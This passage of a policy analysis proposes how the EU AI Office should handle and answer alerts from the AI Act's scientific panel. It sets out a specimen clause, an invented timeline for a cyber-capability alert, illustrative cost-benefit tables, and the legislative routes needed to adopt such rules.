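If the AI Office misses its deadline to respond, the matter should also go to the Board. A tougher rule would force the Office to send the developer a formal request for information whenever it missed a deadline. That would make the developer do extra work because the regulator was late. It would also be hard to reconcile with Article 90, under which the Commission "may" use its powers.

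The European Commission's panel regulation requires the AI Office to report regularly to the Board on the panel's requests for information and what the Office decided about them. The regulation has no such rule for closed alerts, which matter at least as much.

### Publication and withdrawal

The AI Office could publish the number of alerts each year without any risk to security. It could publish the alerts themselves once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Before the ESRB publishes a warning or recommendation, it must tell the addressees, who have the right to publish their own views. A developer should have the same right when the AI Office publishes an alert about its model.

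The panel regulation does not set the number of votes needed to withdraw an alert. If it is 31, the same as for sending one, an alert could stand after losing majority support. Suppose 31 members vote for the invented alert and ten of them change their minds after a new test. Only 21 members still support it. Yet even if all ten vote to withdraw it, 21 of the 29 original opponents must join them, and some may be absent. It would be better for an alert to lapse when new evidence contradicts it, unless a majority votes to confirm it.

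### A specimen clause

The following text is invented. It puts these choices into a form that could replace the current rules on handling alerts.

1. An alert shall identify the model and the versions tested. It shall state the evidence, how likely the panel considers the danger to be, and what would change its view. It may propose an action.
2. The AI Office shall acknowledge the alert within two working days and send the developer as much of it as security allows.
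3. Within 14 days of receiving the alert, the AI Office shall accept it, accept it in part, refuse it, or name the test that will settle the matter. It shall give reasons that address the panel's main evidence. It may stop the clock once, for up to seven days, to obtain information from the panel.
4. If a test is necessary, the AI Office shall give its final answer within 60 days of receiving the alert.
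5. One third of the panel's members may object once to an answer, within 14 days, by naming the evidence it does not address. The AI Office shall reply within 14 days.
6. If the AI Office misses a deadline, or those members find its second reply inadequate, the panel shall inform the Board.
7. The AI Office shall publish the alert and its answers within six months, except for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.
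8. If new evidence contradicts an alert, the alert lapses unless a majority of the panel's members confirm it within 14 days.
9. This clause places no obligation on developers or deployers. Only a measure that a competent authority adopts under the Act can bind them.

### The invented alert, day by day

Assume that the developer trained the invented model above the compute threshold, so the Commission does not have to designate it before testing it.

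| Day | Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The panel sends the alert by 34 votes. It puts the chance that the model can break into real networks at 10% and proposes a test without safeguards. |
| 2 | 3 March | The AI Office acknowledges the alert and sends the developer a version that leaves out how the experts removed the safeguards. |
| 4 | 5 March | The AI Office asks the panel for its logs, which stops the clock. |
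| 7 | 8 March | The panel supplies them. The deadline moves from 15 to 18 March. |
| 10 | 11 March | The developer writes that the logs come from an older version. It offers no test of the current one. |
| 17 | 18 March | The AI Office answers that it cannot tell yet and names the test. The Commission requests the developer's own results and access to the model. |
| 45 | 15 April | Evaluators who did not work on the alert get the current version to break into a realistic test network. |
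| 52 | 22 April | In a structured dialogue, the developer offers stronger safeguards and a limit on who can use the model for security work. |
| 60 | 30 April | The AI Office accepts the alert. The Commission makes the developer's commitments binding from 14 May. |
| 74 | 14 May | The developer changes the model on its servers, and the change reaches all 5,000 firms. |

The developer could ignore the alert until 18 March, when the Commission used its own powers. The 5,000 firms never have to write to anyone. If some of them ran their own copies of the model, national authorities would have to deal with those separately.

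This timetable is optimistic. Four weeks is short for a difficult evaluation, and the Commission could easily need more than eight days to make the commitments binding. In that case the final answer would accept the alert and give a date for the decision.

Suppose that on 18 March the AI Office had written only that it saw no grounds for action. Twenty members could object by 1 April that the Office had not explained the logs, and its second reply would be due by 15 April. If no reply arrived, the panel would tell the Board on 16 April, less than seven weeks after sending the alert.

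### How strong the evidence has to be

A response is worth its cost when

chance that the alert is right × harm the response would avert > cost of the response.

A response is worth its cost if the chance that the alert is right is at least the cost divided by the harm the response would avert. The illustrative figures below assume that criminals would do €400 million of damage with the invented model if the alert is right and nobody acts, and that withdrawing the model would cost each of the 5,000 firms €60,000.

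| Response | Cost | Harm averted if the alert is right | Lowest chance that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned reply | €20,000 | €4 million (1%) | 0.5% |
| Test without safeguards | €1 million | €100 million (25%) | 1% |
| Restriction on risky uses | €30 million | €200 million (50%) | 15% |
| Withdrawal | €300 million | €360 million (90%) | 83% |

A reply averts a little harm on average, even though it does not itself stop an attack, because the AI Office will occasionally realise when it has to give reasons for its decision that it has none. At the panel's estimate of 10%, the expected harm averted is €400,000, twenty times the cost of the reply. At the same estimate, withdrawal would avert an expected €36 million in harm but cost €300 million.

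The test is valuable because its result changes the estimate. Suppose the model breaks in 90% of the time if it is dangerous and 5% of the time if it isn't, perhaps because the test network is easier to enter than a real one. Out of 1,000 alerts like this one, 100 would be right, and testing would show a break-in for 90 of them. It would also show one for 45 of the 900 mistaken alerts. A break-in therefore raises the chance that the alert is right from 10% to 90 in 135, or 67%, and a failed attempt lowers it to about 1%. At 67%, the restriction is clearly justified, but withdrawal still is not.

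Withdrawal would be a poor choice here even if the alert were certainly right, because it would cost €270 million more than the restriction and avert only €160 million more in harm.

These results depend on the size of the harm. If the damage could reach €4 billion, withdrawal would pass the simple test at a probability of 8%, below the panel's estimate, although restricting the model first would still be the better choice at 10%. At €40 billion, even a 2% chance would justify immediate withdrawal over a restriction. Weak evidence can therefore justify drastic action if the possible harm is large enough, but the decision then depends almost entirely on the estimate of harm, which is mostly guesswork for a danger that has never occurred. That is a good reason not to let an alert trigger a withdrawal automatically. Someone with legal responsibility should have to decide whether to believe the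 estimate.

### Experts may send fewer alerts

If an alert led straight to a restriction or a withdrawal, some experts would hesitate to vote for it. No study has tested this on AI experts, but there is good evidence from juries. In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) used the records of London's Old Bailey court from 1715 to 1900. Parliament abolished the death penalty for different offences at different times, so the researchers could compare verdicts before and after each change with verdicts for other offences. They found that juries were more lenient when the punishment was more severe.

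Hanging a stranger is very different from inconveniencing a technology company. A closer case is the World Health Organization's emergency committee on the new coronavirus, which at first advised against declaring an international emergency in January 2020. According to the WHO's statement of 23 January, several members thought it was too early because the declaration was "restrictive and binary", and the committee suggested creating an intermediate level of alert. The all-or-nothing form of the alert was only one reason for waiting, since the members also had little evidence yet of the virus spreading outside China. The WHO declared the emergency a week later.

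The panel's voting rule would magnify any such reluctance. As a rough illustration, suppose the 60 members vote independently. If each has a 60% chance of voting for an alert, the chance of reaching 31 votes is above 90%. If heavier consequences reduce each member's chance to 50%, the chance of reaching 31 votes falls to about 45%. Real experts discuss the evidence and influence one another, so the drop might be smaller or larger.

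The specimen clause limits this effect because members who vote for an alert are voting only to make the AI Office answer. Letting a third of the members send an alert would limit it further, but it seems wiser to keep the majority rule until the panel has sent a few alerts. The panel regulation justifies that rule by what an alert may mean for the developer, and this argument is weaker if the immediate result is a letter from the AI Office to the panel. But a lower threshold would bring more alerts, and weaker ones, to the same small staff at the AI Office.

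### Addressees may learn to write empty explanations

Companies listed on European stock exchanges have long had to follow a corporate governance code or explain why they don't. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave shareholders standard explanations containing very little information. In a 2011 green paper, the European Commission cited a study of several member states in which companies failed to give an adequate explanation in more than 60% of the cases where they departed from a recommendation.

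The Commission responded in 2014 by recommending that a company explain how it has departed from the code and why, how it made that decision, when it expects to comply if the departure is temporary, and what it is doing instead. The AI Office could reasonably hold itself to the same standard when it closes an alert.

Detailed requirements can produce longer boilerplate. Most shareholders own small stakes in many companies and have little reason to study each explanation, but the panel wrote the alert, so it will notice if the reply avoids the evidence. Checking replies takes time, so a duty to reply would work better if the Commission paid two or three panel members to do it.

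### Which rules would have to change

Much of this is possible without new legislation.

| Route | Who decides | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's rules of procedure | Panel, in agreement with its secretariat | Contents of an alert, estimates of likelihood, separate votes on proposed actions, votes on withdrawal |
| Amended panel regulation | Commission, with a committee of member states | Reasons for closing an alert, limits on stopping the clock, objections, reports to the Board, publication, pay |
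| Amended AI Act | European Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Duties on developers or deployers to answer the panel, mandatory evaluations, alerts about narrow models |

The panel could start with its own rules, though it cannot use them to impose a duty on the AI Office. The regulation allows the panel to add "more specific procedures" for alerts and requires it to publish its rules of procedure. The European Commission's panel page, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists the members and links to their declarations but does not mention any rules of procedure, so the panel may still be drafting them.

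Most of the specimen clause belongs in the panel regulation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the Commission must set out the "conditions, procedures and detailed arrangements" for the panel to issue alerts. The Commission has already used this power to give the AI Office a two-week deadline, and to make it state reasons when it refuses a request for information, although the power could be read as covering only how the panel sends an alert and not how the Office answers it. Requiring the Office to give reasons for closing an alert would be a small addition.

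The Commission would have to propose this stricter rule for itself. A committee of member-state representatives would then vote on the draft under the EU's examination procedure and could block it by a qualified majority. The possible review of the panel's size, mentioned in the regulation's recitals, would be a convenient time to propose the rule.

Any duty that binds someone outside the Commission needs a change to the Act. An ESRB-style duty to justify inaction to the European Parliament and the Council probably needs one too, since Article 90 gives neither of them a role. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus went through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament and the Council must both agree. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, it took 250 days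 from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to entry into force on 27 July 2026. That was quick for EU legislation. Lawmakers had a strong reason to hurry, because the rules for high-risk systems that they wanted to postpone would otherwise have applied from 2 August, whereas a new duty to answer experts would have no such deadline.
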